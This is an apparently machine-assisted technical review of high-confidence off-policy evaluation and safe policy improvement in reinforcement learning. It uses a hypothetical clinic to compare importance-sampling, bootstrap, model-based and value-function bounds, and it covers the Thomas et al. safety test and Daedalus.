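According to Wang and colleagues, avoiding exponential growth in the error requires either data that closely resemble what the candidate would produce or features that satisfy a stronger condition, completeness. Completeness means that if the value of the next situation is any weighted sum of the features, the expected value one step earlier is also a weighted sum of them. Value-function methods depend on conditions like this. Under a condition of this kind, *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) proves that the error grows with the square of the horizon and that no method can do much better.

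Having whole trajectories also helps. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, keep the assumption that the features fit every policy. They add a known logging policy that reaches every situation and action at least 1/C times as often as any other policy could. For an error of ε, their method needs a number of trajectories proportional to

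C⁵ × H⁷ × d³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. If the features fit only the candidate, they report, the requirement is exponential in the horizon again. A polynomial guarantee is not necessarily a practical one, either. With C, H and d all equal to 10 and ε equal to 0.1, the expression comes to 10¹⁷. This is an amount of data that the proof shows to be sufficient, and the method may work with far less, but nobody could rely on the guarantee itself at that size.

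### Rare harms

A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 lowers the average return by at most 0.0001, which is too small a change to show up in a bound on the average. A hospital may therefore want a separate upper limit on how often the candidate policy causes such a harm.

Suppose the hospital ran the candidate itself n times and saw no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. A thousand runs without harm show only that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without harm.

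Logs from another policy usually give a weaker limit. If n logged trajectories contain no harm, the logging policy's own rate is below about 3/n. With full support, the candidate's rate can be higher than the logging policy's by a factor of up to the largest importance weight, so the limit for the candidate is

3 × (largest weight) / n

For the clinic's 1,000 patients this is 2.7 per cent, nine times the limit from a trial of the same size.

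Dividing 3 by the effective sample size instead can give a limit that is too low. Take the mild change from a 10 to a 20 per cent chance of B at each of twenty decisions, and suppose the treatment harms exactly those patients who receive B seven times or more. This happens to 0.24 per cent of patients under the logging policy and 8.7 per cent under the candidate. A log of 1,000 patients has a 9 per cent chance of containing no harm, so a valid 95 per cent limit computed from a log with no harm must be at least 8.7 per cent. The effective sample size is about 122, and dividing 3 by it would give only 2.5 per cent. A log can therefore give a fairly good estimate of a candidate's average return and still contain no sign of a serious danger.

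### Designing the log in advance

Organisations that expect to evaluate new policies can make their future logs much more useful, most easily by storing the probability of each action when the policy chooses it. If the software changes every week and records only the action, an analyst may have no reliable way to recover the probability a year later.

The next step is to randomise more. The table shows what happens if the clinic chooses B more often while logging, with the same threshold of 0.52 and the candidate that chooses B 90 per cent of the time.

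| Probability of B while logging | Patients needed for one decision (large-sample formula) | Mean squared weight after ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 550 | 1.2 billion |
| 28% | 170 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 72 | 141 |

If the logging policy chose each action with equal probability, 100,000 trajectories of ten decisions would have an effective sample size of about 700, compared with practically zero under the original logging policy.

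Equal randomisation wastes data if people already know which policies they are likely to propose. In a clinic with ten treatments, it would give treatment B to only 10 per cent of patients. If B is the only serious alternative to treatment A, the clinic can divide its patients between those two and learn much more about the change it is considering. It would learn nothing about the other eight treatments, so this works only if the clinic guesses correctly which policies will be proposed.

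Randomising can also lower reward, because some of the extra actions may be bad. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) look for the logging policy that explores most while keeping its expected reward at a chosen fraction α of the current policy's. They measure exploration by the smallest probability the logging policy gives any action, since this determines the largest weight that any future candidate could produce.

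If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, it's possible that just one action earns anything, and it could be any of them. The logging policy must therefore give every action at least a fraction α of its current probability. Zhu and Kveton's method starts from these minimums and distributes the remaining probability among the least likely actions, raising them to a common level. They prove that this makes the smallest probability as large as the safety condition allows.

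In their example, the current policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.8. The minimum probabilities are therefore 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.20 to distribute. Raising the first action to the level of the second uses 0.16, and the two share the remaining 0.04, so the logging policy is 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. The usual mixture of the current policy with uniform random choice gives 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48 at the same level of safety. The largest possible weight is 4.9 with this mixture and 3.8 with the first logging policy.

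With only two actions, both approaches give the same answer. At α = 0.8 the clinic would choose B 28 per cent of the time, as in the middle row of the table, and need 170 patients instead of 550. Even if B never worked, the average return while logging would be 0.36, which is 80 per cent of the 0.45 that the current policy would get. Better information about the rewards, such as confidence intervals from past experiments, allows even more exploration. The safety condition applies to the average reward of single decisions, so a clinic worried about a rare but severe reaction to B would also need to limit how many patients receive it.

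## Bounds from approximations, learned models and value functions

An organisation that cannot collect a better log can still get a higher bound from its existing one by assuming more. It can assume that the average of the reweighted returns is close to normally distributed, that a learned model describes the environment, or that the candidate's future rewards follow a pattern of a known form. Most of the resulting bounds are approximate, and those with a proven error rate depend on an assumption about the environment that may be impossible to confirm from the log.

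### The t-test

Student's t-test is the usual way to put a confidence bound on an average. Applied to n reweighted returns, it gives the lower bound

X̄ − t × s / √n

where s is their sample standard deviation and t comes from a standard table. At δ = 0.05, t is about 1.65 for large samples, so this is the large-sample formula under which the clinic accepts the candidate at about 550 records. The formula contains no term for the largest possible value, because it treats X̄ as normally distributed. In the two-treatment clinic with 1,000 typical records, the bound is 0.56, compared with 0.51 for smoothing and 0.41 for empirical Bernstein.

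In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) measured how this assumption affects the error rate. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computed 95 per cent lower bounds on its mean in 100,000 trials. The strict bound from the truncation theorem never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent with small samples and rose towards 5 per cent as the samples grew. The error rate of BCa, a version of the bootstrap, stayed near 5 per cent at every sample size.

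The t-test is conservative here because the average and the standard deviation rise together. In a log of 100 patients, the clinic expects seven successes with B, which give an average of 0.68 and a margin of 0.38. If twelve occur by chance, the average rises to 1.13, but the additional 9s also raise the margin to 0.49, so the bound is 0.64, still below the true value of 0.68. The bound exceeds the true value only when there are at least thirteen successes, which happens in about 2 per cent of logs.

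When the lower tail is long, the same effect makes the bound too high more often than its confidence level allows. Suppose the clinic scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1, reweights these scores, and adds 1 to their average. The estimate is still unbiased, but each failure with B now counts as −9, and the clinic expects only three such failures in 100 patients. A log with one or none of them has a high average and a small standard deviation. The bound is about 0.71 with one such failure and about 0.94 with none. The table shows how often the clinic's 95 per cent bound would be too high.

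| Records | Success 1, failure 0 | Success 0, failure −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 8% |

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, also got overconfident bounds from the bootstrap in preliminary experiments with unscaled returns, so they rescaled all returns to between 0 and 1 before reweighting. Doubly robust scores can have a long lower tail even when rewards are never negative.

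The gamma distribution is also a fairly mild test. Its skewness, a measure of asymmetry, is 1.4, while the clinic's reweighted returns have a skewness of 3.4. The t-test's departure from 5 per cent is roughly proportional to skewness divided by √n, so the clinic would need about six times as many records to get equally close. Reweighted returns from long trajectories are usually far more skewed than the clinic's.

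Thomas and colleagues call a procedure "semi-safe" if its error rate would hold under one reasonable but false assumption, such as normality. They argue that with many trajectories, this assumption may matter less than the assumption that the environment never changes, which the strict bounds also need. This argument is good for a log of thousands of short trajectories, but weak when a few large importance weights dominate the estimate.

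### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses the log to estimate how much the average would vary from one log to another. The analyst draws n trajectories from the log at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the estimate from this resampled log. After doing this 2,000 times, the analyst sorts the results and takes the hundredth lowest as the 95 per cent lower bound. This simple version, called the percentile bootstrap, works with any estimator, including the weighted one.

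BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") changes which of the sorted resampled averages becomes the bound. It makes one correction based on the share of resampled averages below the original average, and another based on skewness, which the analyst measures by leaving out one record at a time and recalculating the average. When the data have a long upper tail, both corrections raise the bound. For a typical clinic log of 100 patients, BCa uses roughly the 8th percentile of the resampled averages instead of the 5th, which removes much of the t-test's excess conservatism.

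Thomas and colleagues point out that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa, though it can also exceed the intended error rate for some distributions. The bootstrap can only resample what the log contains, so if a log has no failures with B, neither does any resampled log, and the bootstrap will treat B as if it never fails.

### Learned models of the environment

Reweighting does not use regularities in how the environment works. An analyst who learns a model of the environment can simulate the candidate policy and average the simulated returns, without multiplying importance weights.

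Hanna and colleagues combine such models with the percentile bootstrap in two ways. In the model-based bootstrap, the analyst fits a new model to every resampled log, simulates the candidate in it and records the average return. The spread of these averages reflects how much the model depends on the particular trajectories in the log. The weighted doubly robust bootstrap uses a model only to reduce the variance of a self-normalised, reweighted estimate. To save computing time, they fitted this model once, to the whole log, and reused it for every resampled log.

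They tested both methods on a version of mountain car with up to 100 decisions. The logging policy chose actions at random, and the candidate reached the goal in about 35 steps. They generated 400 logs of each size and simulated a million runs of the candidate to find its true performance. Both methods produced bounds close to that value with fewer trajectories than the reweighted bootstraps needed. Their error rates were far below 5 per cent, except with only two trajectories, when every method's error rate could exceed 5 per cent.

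This safety came partly from how the model handled actions missing from the log. If the log contained no example of an action in some situation, the model predicted that the action would leave the car where it was. That is pessimistic in mountain car, because every step before the goal lowers the return by one point. Optimistic predictions in those cases could have made the bounds too high.

The other test, CliffWorld, shows the effect of a model with the wrong form. An agent moves on a plane between cliffs towards a goal, and its position and velocity follow linear equations with random noise. Hanna and colleagues fitted one model with linear equations and another with the squares and cubes of each variable but not the variable itself, so the second could never match the true motion. The second model's lower bound quickly settled well below the candidate's true performance. The doubly robust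 bootstrap with the same wrong model was at first worse than reweighting without a model, but it improved as the log grew.

The wrong model happened to be pessimistic. An optimistic model would be dangerous, because its bound would be too high more often as the log grew. Suppose a model of the clinic always overstates the candidate's performance by 0.04, and its estimates vary as little as those of the best possible estimator, with a standard error of 1.3/√n. A nominal 95 per cent bound would then be too high in about 9 per cent of logs with 100 records, 25 per cent with 1,000 and 92 per cent with 10,000. The bootstrap cannot detect this error, since every resampled log leads to the same kind of mistake.

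Hanna and colleagues prove a limit on the size of this error:

|model's estimate − true performance| ≤ 2√2 × (largest possible return) × √D

D measures how much the model's probabilities for the candidate's trajectories differ from the real ones. An analyst could in principle subtract this limit from the bound, but the limit is too large to be useful. With returns between 0 and 1, even D = 0.01 gives a limit of 0.28, more than the clinic's gap of 0.16. They recommend testing the model's predictions on trajectories held out from the fitting, with importance weights so that the test reflects the situations the candidate would meet. If the model fails this test, the analyst should use another method.

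The doubly robust bootstrap avoids lasting model error, but with small samples its self-normalised weights still bias the estimate towards the logging policy's performance. If the logging policy is better than the policy being evaluated, the bound can be too high. Hanna and colleagues consider this harmless when the threshold is the logging policy's own performance, because the bias moves the estimate towards that threshold but not past it. The bias is dangerous when the threshold is lower. For example, a hospital that would accept a slightly worse but much cheaper treatment policy could approve one that is much worse.

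In some applications a model may be the only option. Without the logging probabilities, the analyst can't calculate importance weights. If the candidate policy is deterministic, the weight is zero for every trajectory in which the logging policy ever chose a different action, which may be all of them.

### Regenerating the log

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) generates new trajectories, whereas resampling can only repeat whole trajectories that occurred. The method applies to environments with few situations and actions. The analyst counts how often each action in each situation led to each next situation, and uses these frequencies as a model. The analyst then simulates the logging policy in the model to create a new log, estimates the candidate's performance from it, and repeats this many times. The spread of the estimates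 determines the width of the interval.

The method must simulate the logging policy rather than the candidate to reproduce the errors that come from having a log of another policy's decisions. It needs only single steps, so it can also use fragments of trajectories. The paper proves that the true confidence level approaches the stated one as the log grows, if the logging policy sometimes reaches every situation and action that the candidate would.

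One of its tests is a cliff-walking game in which the agent loses 50 points for falling and 1 for any other move. The logging policy was a more random version of the candidate. The table shows how often two-sided 95 per cent intervals contained the candidate's true performance, and their width in points.

| Trajectories | Resampled trajectories: coverage | Width | Regenerated logs: coverage | Width |
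|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 944 | 72% | 687 |
| 100 | 99% | 67 | 86% | 96 |
| 200 | 94% | 5.6 | 88% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 93% | 3.5 | 95% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

Each coverage figure comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little, but 72 per cent is far below 95. According to the paper, the new method gives much shorter intervals in this game but has lower coverage in small logs. At the 95 per cent level, the table supports this only for 50 trajectories, where an interval 687 points wide is too wide to be useful. With 100 trajectories the new intervals were wider and had lower coverage, and with 200 or more the widths were the same.

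The method did better in a simpler environment with two situations and ten decisions. With 100 trajectories, its intervals were 1.36 wide and contained the true value 93 per cent of the time, compared with a width of 1.53 and coverage of 92 per cent for resampling. The advantage disappeared by 1,000 trajectories. The tables combine misses above and below, so they do not show how often a lower bound alone would have been too high.

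### Adding simulated runs to the log

A generative model can produce any number of simulated runs, but adding them to the real log can make a confidence interval too narrow. The extra runs shrink the standard error as if they were new evidence, though they all share the model's mistakes. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an inventory simulator, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot and real hospital records of potassium treatment. When simulated and real runs were mixed and reweighted together, the 95 per cent interval missed the true value in all four. In the sepsis simulator, the interval was only 0.008 wide, while valid intervals were more than 1 wide.

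Their method for a policy's average performance, DR-PPI, uses the real runs to correct the simulated ones. The analyst fits a model to half of the log, simulates the candidate many times and averages the returns. For each real run in the other half, the analyst also simulates the candidate from the same starting situation. The estimate is

average simulated return + average of (reweighted real return − average simulated return from the same start)

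The model's errors cancel on average, as in doubly robust estimation. The analyst then swaps the halves, averages the two estimates and uses the normal approximation to calculate an interval. The confidence level is correct for large logs even if the model is wrong. The table below shows the widths of the 95 per cent intervals.

| Data | Importance sampling, normal approximation | Importance sampling, bootstrap | DR-PPI |
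|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1,930 | 1,982 | 1,918 |
| Sepsis simulator | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| Running robot | 282 | 272 | 282 |
| Hospital records | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

In repeated tests, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but they were noticeably narrower only in the sepsis simulator. Mandyam and colleagues explain that the method helps when the environment is random and the model is good. The formula suggests that the method is also limited because the simulated return it subtracts depends only on where the run started, while the weight still multiplies the whole real return. In the clinic, every patient starts in the same situation, so the simulated return is a constant and subtracting it leaves the variance at 5.2. Standard doubly robust estimation would reduce the variance to about 1.7.

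They advise using whichever interval is narrower, the one from DR-PPI or the one from the importance-sampling bootstrap. That can raise the error rate, since the narrower interval may be narrow by chance. If each misses the true value 5 per cent of the time, the chosen one could miss it up to 10 per cent of the time. In practice they also cap the largest weights at √n, which their proofs do not account for. The method still needs the logging probabilities, and errors in them can lower coverage. In the inventory problem, each of eleven actions had a true logging probability of 0.091. When the analyst's figures were 0.02 too high for five actions and 0.02 too low for five others, coverage fell from 96 to 82 per cent.

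The paper's other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for one starting situation, such as patients at a particular stage of a disease. It measures how much real returns differ from simulated ones that began in the same situation, reweights these differences, and adds the range of the middle 95 per cent to the model's estimate. For the running robot, where the true value was about 1,990, the interval was 40 wide, compared with 190 for an earlier method of the same kind. Coverage ranged from 92 to 98 per cent across the four problems.

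The theorem behind CP-Gen applies to the difference in a single pair of runs, not the average difference. Suppose the model is exactly right for 98 per cent of patients but misses a complication that lowers the return by 1 for the other 2 per cent. The middle 95 per cent of the differences are zero, so the band has no width, but the true average return is 0.02 below the model's estimate. A hospital worried about rare complications therefore cannot rely on this band as a guaranteed lower bound on the average return.

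### Value functions and the Bellman equation

Value-function methods also avoid importance weights, but they do not need to simulate the environment. The value function Q(s, a) is the total reward the candidate can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation and a′ the candidate's action there. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a machine is always in the same situation and earns 0.5 per step on average. With γ = 0.9, its value q satisfies q = 0.5 + 0.9q, so q = 5.

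The equation links each step only to the next, so an analyst can check a proposed value function against each logged step without calculating the probability of a whole trajectory. This avoids the product of weights that grows exponentially with the horizon. The check also doesn't require the probability that the logging policy chose an action, because it uses only what happened after the action.

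### Keeping every value function that fits

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, turn this check into a lower bound. For a proposed function Q, each logged step has a residual:

residual = r + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) over the candidate's actions) − Q(s, a)

For the true value function, residuals average zero in every situation. Checking whether the average squared residual is small is not a reliable test for this, because randomness in the rewards can make that average large even for the true value function. If the machine earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true value q = 5 gives residuals of −0.5 and 0.5, so the average squared residual is 0.25.

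Feng and colleagues multiply the residuals of pairs of different steps instead, since chance variation in independent steps cancels on average. They give each pair a weight K, called a kernel, which is larger when the two steps involve similar situations and actions. The kernel Bellman loss is

loss(Q) = (1/n²) × Σ residual_i × K(i, j) × residual_j, summed over all pairs i and j

The sum also pairs each step with itself, which keeps the loss from being negative and has little effect when the log is large. With unlimited data, the loss is zero only for the true value function.

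The analyst chooses a class of possible value functions and a limit λ that the true function's loss will exceed with probability at most δ. The lower bound is the smallest performance that any function in the class with a loss of at most λ gives for the candidate policy. If the true value function is in the class and its loss is at most λ, it is one of the functions considered, so the smallest value cannot be above the policy's true performance. A small additional allowance covers chance in sampling the starting situations.

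Suppose that, for the machine, K is 1 for every pair, the logged rewards average exactly 0.5 and λ is 0.0025. The loss is then (0.5 − 0.1q)², and q must lie between 4.5 and 5.5, so the lower bound is 4.5. For realistic problems, Feng and colleagues restrict the class so that finding the lowest value is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

The method is only as good as λ, and the proven value is very large. For rewards up to 1 and a kernel no larger than 1, it is roughly

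λ = 8 / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2/δ) / n )

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.10, the method needs about 31 million logged steps to rule out q = 0 for the machine, while Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the rewards would need five steps. The loss depends on the square of the error in Q, and λ shrinks only as 1/√n, so the width of the interval shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/4). Halving the width therefore takes about 16 times as much data.

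Feng and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pendulum and on moving a puck up a hill, with γ = 0.95 and typically 20 runs of 50 or 100 steps. They report tight intervals that contained the true value and narrowed with more data. But with 1,000 or 2,000 steps in total, the proven λ is too large to exclude a function that is zero everywhere, so the tightness must come from restricting the class of functions or from using a smaller λ. They found that fewer features tightened the intervals but made the class more likely to leave out the true function.

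The same calculation can test an existing value estimate. If the value function's loss is above λ, the method finds the smallest change that brings the loss within that limit. In the pendulum experiments, the method did not change an accurate estimate until the interval became narrow enough to exclude it.

### The linear method

Duan and Wang derive a bound by regression, assuming that value functions are weighted sums of d known features. Their method, fitted Q-iteration, works backward from the last decision, where it fits the weights to the logged rewards. At each earlier decision, it fits them to the reward plus the predicted value of what came next. For a fixed number of decisions, this takes only a few matrix operations.

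The margin is a sum of one term per decision, so errors add up over the decisions instead of multiplying. Each term is larger when more decisions remain and when the logged data contain little information about the features the candidate policy would encounter at that point. The log can come from one long run, even if the logging policy changed as it learned, because the proof requires only that the steps are in time order.

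The proven margin is large here too. Suppose there are ten combinations of situation and action, and both policies visit them equally often. With eleven decisions, rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 logged steps and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 100, although no return can exceed 11. Reducing it to 1 would take more than 400 million steps. The estimate is much better than the margin guarantees. In small environments, the model-based bootstrap used the same estimate, and its approximate intervals in the test with ten decisions were only 0.39 wide with 1,000 trajectories.

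The two value-function methods and a strict bound on reweighted returns need different things:

| | Reweighted returns | Kernel Bellman | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies weights across decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Needs the logging probabilities | Yes | No | No |
| Must the recorded situation include everything relevant to what follows? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption about value functions | None | The class contains the candidate's true value function | The features can express the rewards and satisfy completeness |

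Duan and Wang's linear method makes the stronger assumption. It requires that the features can express the target of every regression it runs, while Feng and colleagues require only that the function class contain one particular function.

### When the class leaves out the true function

Suppose two kinds of machine, X and Y, earn 0.8 and 0.2 per step, so their true values at γ = 0.9 are 8 and 2. Half of the log comes from each kind, and the candidate policy will run only on Y. The analyst's features do not distinguish the two kinds, so every function in the class gives both the same value q.

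The linear method would fit the average reward of 0.5 and estimate a value of 5. As the log grew, the margin around this estimate would shrink, and the lower bound would end up far above the true value of 2, with no sign of the error in the calculation.

The kernel method can sometimes reveal the problem. If K is 1 for steps from the same kind of machine and 0 otherwise, the loss in a large log is

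¼ × [ (0.8 − 0.1q)² + (0.2 − 0.1q)² ]

This is never less than 0.045, so when λ is below that, no function in the class fits and the analyst learns that the class is wrong. When λ is above 0.09, the possible values for Y include the correct one, so the bound is valid. But when λ is between these two numbers, some functions fit and none of them gives Y its correct value. At λ = 0.06, for example, the method gives a lower bound of about 3.3 for a policy whose true value is 2.

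## The safety test: choosing a candidate, then accepting or rejecting it

The bounds described so far take the candidate policy as given. In practice, an analyst usually finds it by searching the log for a policy that looks better than the current one. A bound computed from the same log is then no longer valid, because the search favours policies that were lucky in that log. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues keep the guarantee by separating the search from the test:

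1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a search part and the rest in a test part.
2. Use the search part alone to choose a single candidate.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test part.
4. Return the candidate if its bound reaches the threshold. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

A candidate whose true average is below the threshold passes with probability at most δ, because the test part of the data had no influence on which candidate the analyst chose. The analyst can therefore use any method to search for a candidate. The limit on the error rate is strict if step 3 uses the truncation theorem and approximate if it uses the t-test or the bootstrap.

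"No Solution Found" leaves the current policy in place. It does not show that the candidate is bad, since the log may be too small. If the clinic has 1,000 patients on record, 800 are left for the test. In a typical log, this lowers the large-sample bound for the candidate that chooses B 90 per cent of the time from 0.56 to 0.55, and the clinic still accepts the candidate.

### Searching for a policy that will pass

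The policy with the highest estimated performance is often a poor choice of candidate. In the version of the clinic with a rare treatment C, the logging policy gives C to one patient in 1,000, and C succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A policy that gave C to everyone would have a true average of 0.70, slightly better than 0.68. But each success in the data would count as 1,000, and with 800 test patients the large-sample bound would typically be about −0.8, so the policy would usually fail the test.

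Thomas and colleagues therefore make the search predict the later bound. For each policy it considers, the search takes the average and spread of the reweighted returns in the search part and puts them into the formula for the bound, together with the number of trajectories in the test part. It then looks for the policy with the highest score, where the score is

the estimated performance, if the predicted bound reaches the threshold

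the predicted bound, if it does not

The estimated performance comes from weighted importance sampling. Its bias does not affect the guarantee, because the estimate only helps choose which candidate to test.

With little data, the prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose only one of the 200 patients in the clinic's search part received C, and that patient recovered. For the policy that gives C to everyone, only this patient has a positive weight, so the weighted estimate is 1, the maximum. The average reweighted return is 5, and the t-test predicts a bound of 0.88. The search would choose this policy, and the test on the other 800 patients would reject it more than 99 per cent of the time. The clinic would then have lost its chance to accept the policy based on B. The capped strict bound is less prone to this error, since with only one such patient its prediction is negative at every cap.

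The remedy is to keep the candidate close to the initial policy, which is usually the current one. The search considers only mixtures of the form

α × (new policy) + (1 − α) × (initial policy)

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture can take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small α prevents extreme candidates but also rules out large improvements, so Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation. They divide the search part into up to 20 groups, run the search on all but one, score the resulting policy on the group left out, and repeat this for each group. In the clinic, with 20 groups, the search would include the one patient who received C in 19 of the 20 rounds. In those rounds, a search with α = 1 would choose C for everyone, and the policy would score 0 because no one in the group left out received C. A smaller α would therefore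 have a higher average score.

### Why several candidates cannot share one test

Suppose an analyst skips the split, computes a 95 per cent bound for each of 20 candidates and accepts any that pass. If all 20 are just below the threshold and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Each bound has the right error rate, but the procedure accepts a bad policy in nearly two logs out of three. Bounds from the same log are not independent. If the 20 policies are almost identical, they tend to pass or fail together, and the procedure's error rate stays near 5 per cent. In the worst case, errors for different candidates never coincide, so their rates add up. An automated search may compare thousands of policies, so it can nearly always find one that passes by luck.

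*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) illustrates the problem with 100 identical policies, each assessed from its own random runs. The bounds differ only because the runs do, so choosing the policy with the best bound means choosing the luckiest set of runs. If each bound is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the best of the 100 bounds is wrong 99.4 per cent of the time.

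A reserved test avoids the problem by examining only one candidate, but it cannot use the data used for the search. The alternative is to test several candidates and apply a stricter test to each. The simplest correction is the union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of M candidates at an error rate of δ/M. The total error rate is then at most δ, no matter how the candidates' results are related.

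Joint bounds use those relationships to make a smaller correction. *CSPI-MT* (2024) estimates how strongly the candidates' results vary together and widens all the margins just enough for the bounds to hold simultaneously. With 20 candidates at δ = 0.05, the multiplier on the standard error lies between 1.645 if they are practically identical and about 2.80 if they are independent. By the large-sample formula, the clinic would need these numbers of patients to accept its candidate in a typical log:

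| Method | Patients needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reserved test | 690, of whom 550 are for the test | Everything depends on one candidate |
| Union bound for 20 candidates | 1,600 | Ignores similarity between candidates |
| Joint bounds for 20 candidates | 550 to 1,600 | Usually approximate |

With a union bound, the amount of data needed grows slowly as the list gets longer. A strict bound needs data roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ), so 20 candidates need about twice as much data as one, and 1,000 about 3.3 times as much. But the list must be finite, and the analyst must fix it before looking at the test results. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) combines the two approaches by using one part of the data to draw up a shortlist and another to test every policy on it. The analyst may then choose any policy that passes. Adding new candidates after seeing the others fail would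 require a new argument for the guarantee.

Joint bounds have narrower margins but weaker guarantees. *StepCOPS* (2026) compares corrections for 20 candidates with 200 calibration scores, using them to set a lower limit on the tenth percentile of performance instead of the average. The union bound uses the ninth-lowest score as the limit, while a joint bootstrap uses the twelfth-lowest, which raises the median limit by 63 points. Only the union bound is guaranteed for every sample size.

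*SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when selecting policies, so that no particular log has much influence on which ones it picks. This reduces the effect of chance patterns in the log, so a limited correction is enough to make the bounds valid when the same data is used for selection and testing. The method therefore avoids both splitting the data and testing every candidate.

### Improving the policy repeatedly

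An organisation that has accepted a new policy will collect more data and may want to improve it again. For this, Thomas and colleagues propose Daedalus, named after the mythical inventor who urged his son Icarus to be careful. The algorithm keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial one. In each round, it does the following:

1. Run the policy on the list with the best estimated performance for a fixed number of trajectories, adding one fifth of them to the search part and the rest to the test part.
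2. Choose a candidate and test it.
3. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test part.

Each round has an error rate of at most δ, but the errors can accumulate. The published paper gives min(1, 2δ) as the limit on the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds. This is a misprint, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected to

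min(1, kδ)

At δ = 0.05, the limit is 50 per cent after ten rounds and reaches 100 per cent after 20, when it no longer tells us anything. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k after k rounds, or 40 per cent after ten. But the rounds share the search part, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown whether the lower limit still holds.

An organisation can keep its total error rate at δ over any number of rounds by dividing δ among them, for instance δ/2 for the first round, δ/4 for the second and so on. If δ is 0.05, the tenth round has an error rate of about 0.00005 and needs roughly 3.3 times as much data as a single test at 0.05. A confidence sequence allows repeated tests of one fixed candidate, but each new candidate still needs its own share of δ.

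Emptying the test part wastes data, so Thomas and colleagues prefer a variant, Daedalus2, which keeps it. This weakens the guarantee. The old test data affected which policy was run next, that policy generated new search data, and the next candidate was chosen using that new data. Testing this candidate on the old data is a little like testing a hypothesis on the observations that suggested it. Thomas and colleagues expect the effect to be small compared with the conservatism of the strict bound, but they do not prove it. With the strict bound, Daedalus2's guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

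### The mountain-car results

Thomas and colleagues tested both the single improvement and the repeated version on mountain car, with δ = 0.05 and a threshold equal to the estimated performance of the initial policy. With the strict bound, a single run of the algorithm never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but improved it with 900. They report that cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400, but they don't show the data. The t-test needed fewer trajectories than the strict bound, and the BCa bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods led to an optimal policy.

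With 200 trajectories and an approximate bound, improving the policy once gave an average return of about 0.6, while improving it repeatedly with Daedalus2 gave between 0.7 and 0.86. Repeated improvement used the data better because, after each accepted change, the new trajectories came from a better policy and were more informative about even better policies.

Daedalus2 accepted a bad policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases in mountain car, and never on a small grid problem, whichever bound it used. These rates are well below the permitted 5 per cent, but they are weak evidence of how reliably the test rejects bad candidates, because the initial policy left much room for improvement and most candidates were probably better than it, so accepting them was not an error.

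### How many accepted policies are bad

The error rate δ limits the probability that a run of the procedure returns a bad policy, but all the policies it does return could still be bad. For example, a procedure that ignored the log, returned a terrible policy with probability 0.05 and otherwise returned "No Solution Found" would have an error rate of 5 per cent, even though every policy it returned would be terrible.

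The share of bad policies among those accepted is

(share bad × their pass rate) / (share bad × their pass rate + share good × their pass rate)

In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 candidates, this was 45 of 95, or 47 per cent. The table shows what would change that share, with pass rates calculated using the normal approximation.

| Bad candidates among those submitted | δ | Size of log | Pass rate of good candidates | Bad policies among those accepted |
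|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | Original | 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.05 | Four times as large | 95% | 32% |
| 90% | 0.01 | Original | 25% | 27% |
| 90% | 0.01 | Four times as large | 83% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.05 | Original | 50% | 9% |

A larger log alone can't bring the share below 31 per cent, its value when every good candidate passes. Reducing δ to 0.01 helps more, although with the original log the test then accepts only half as many good candidates. Proposing better candidates helps most, which is another reason to search for them carefully.

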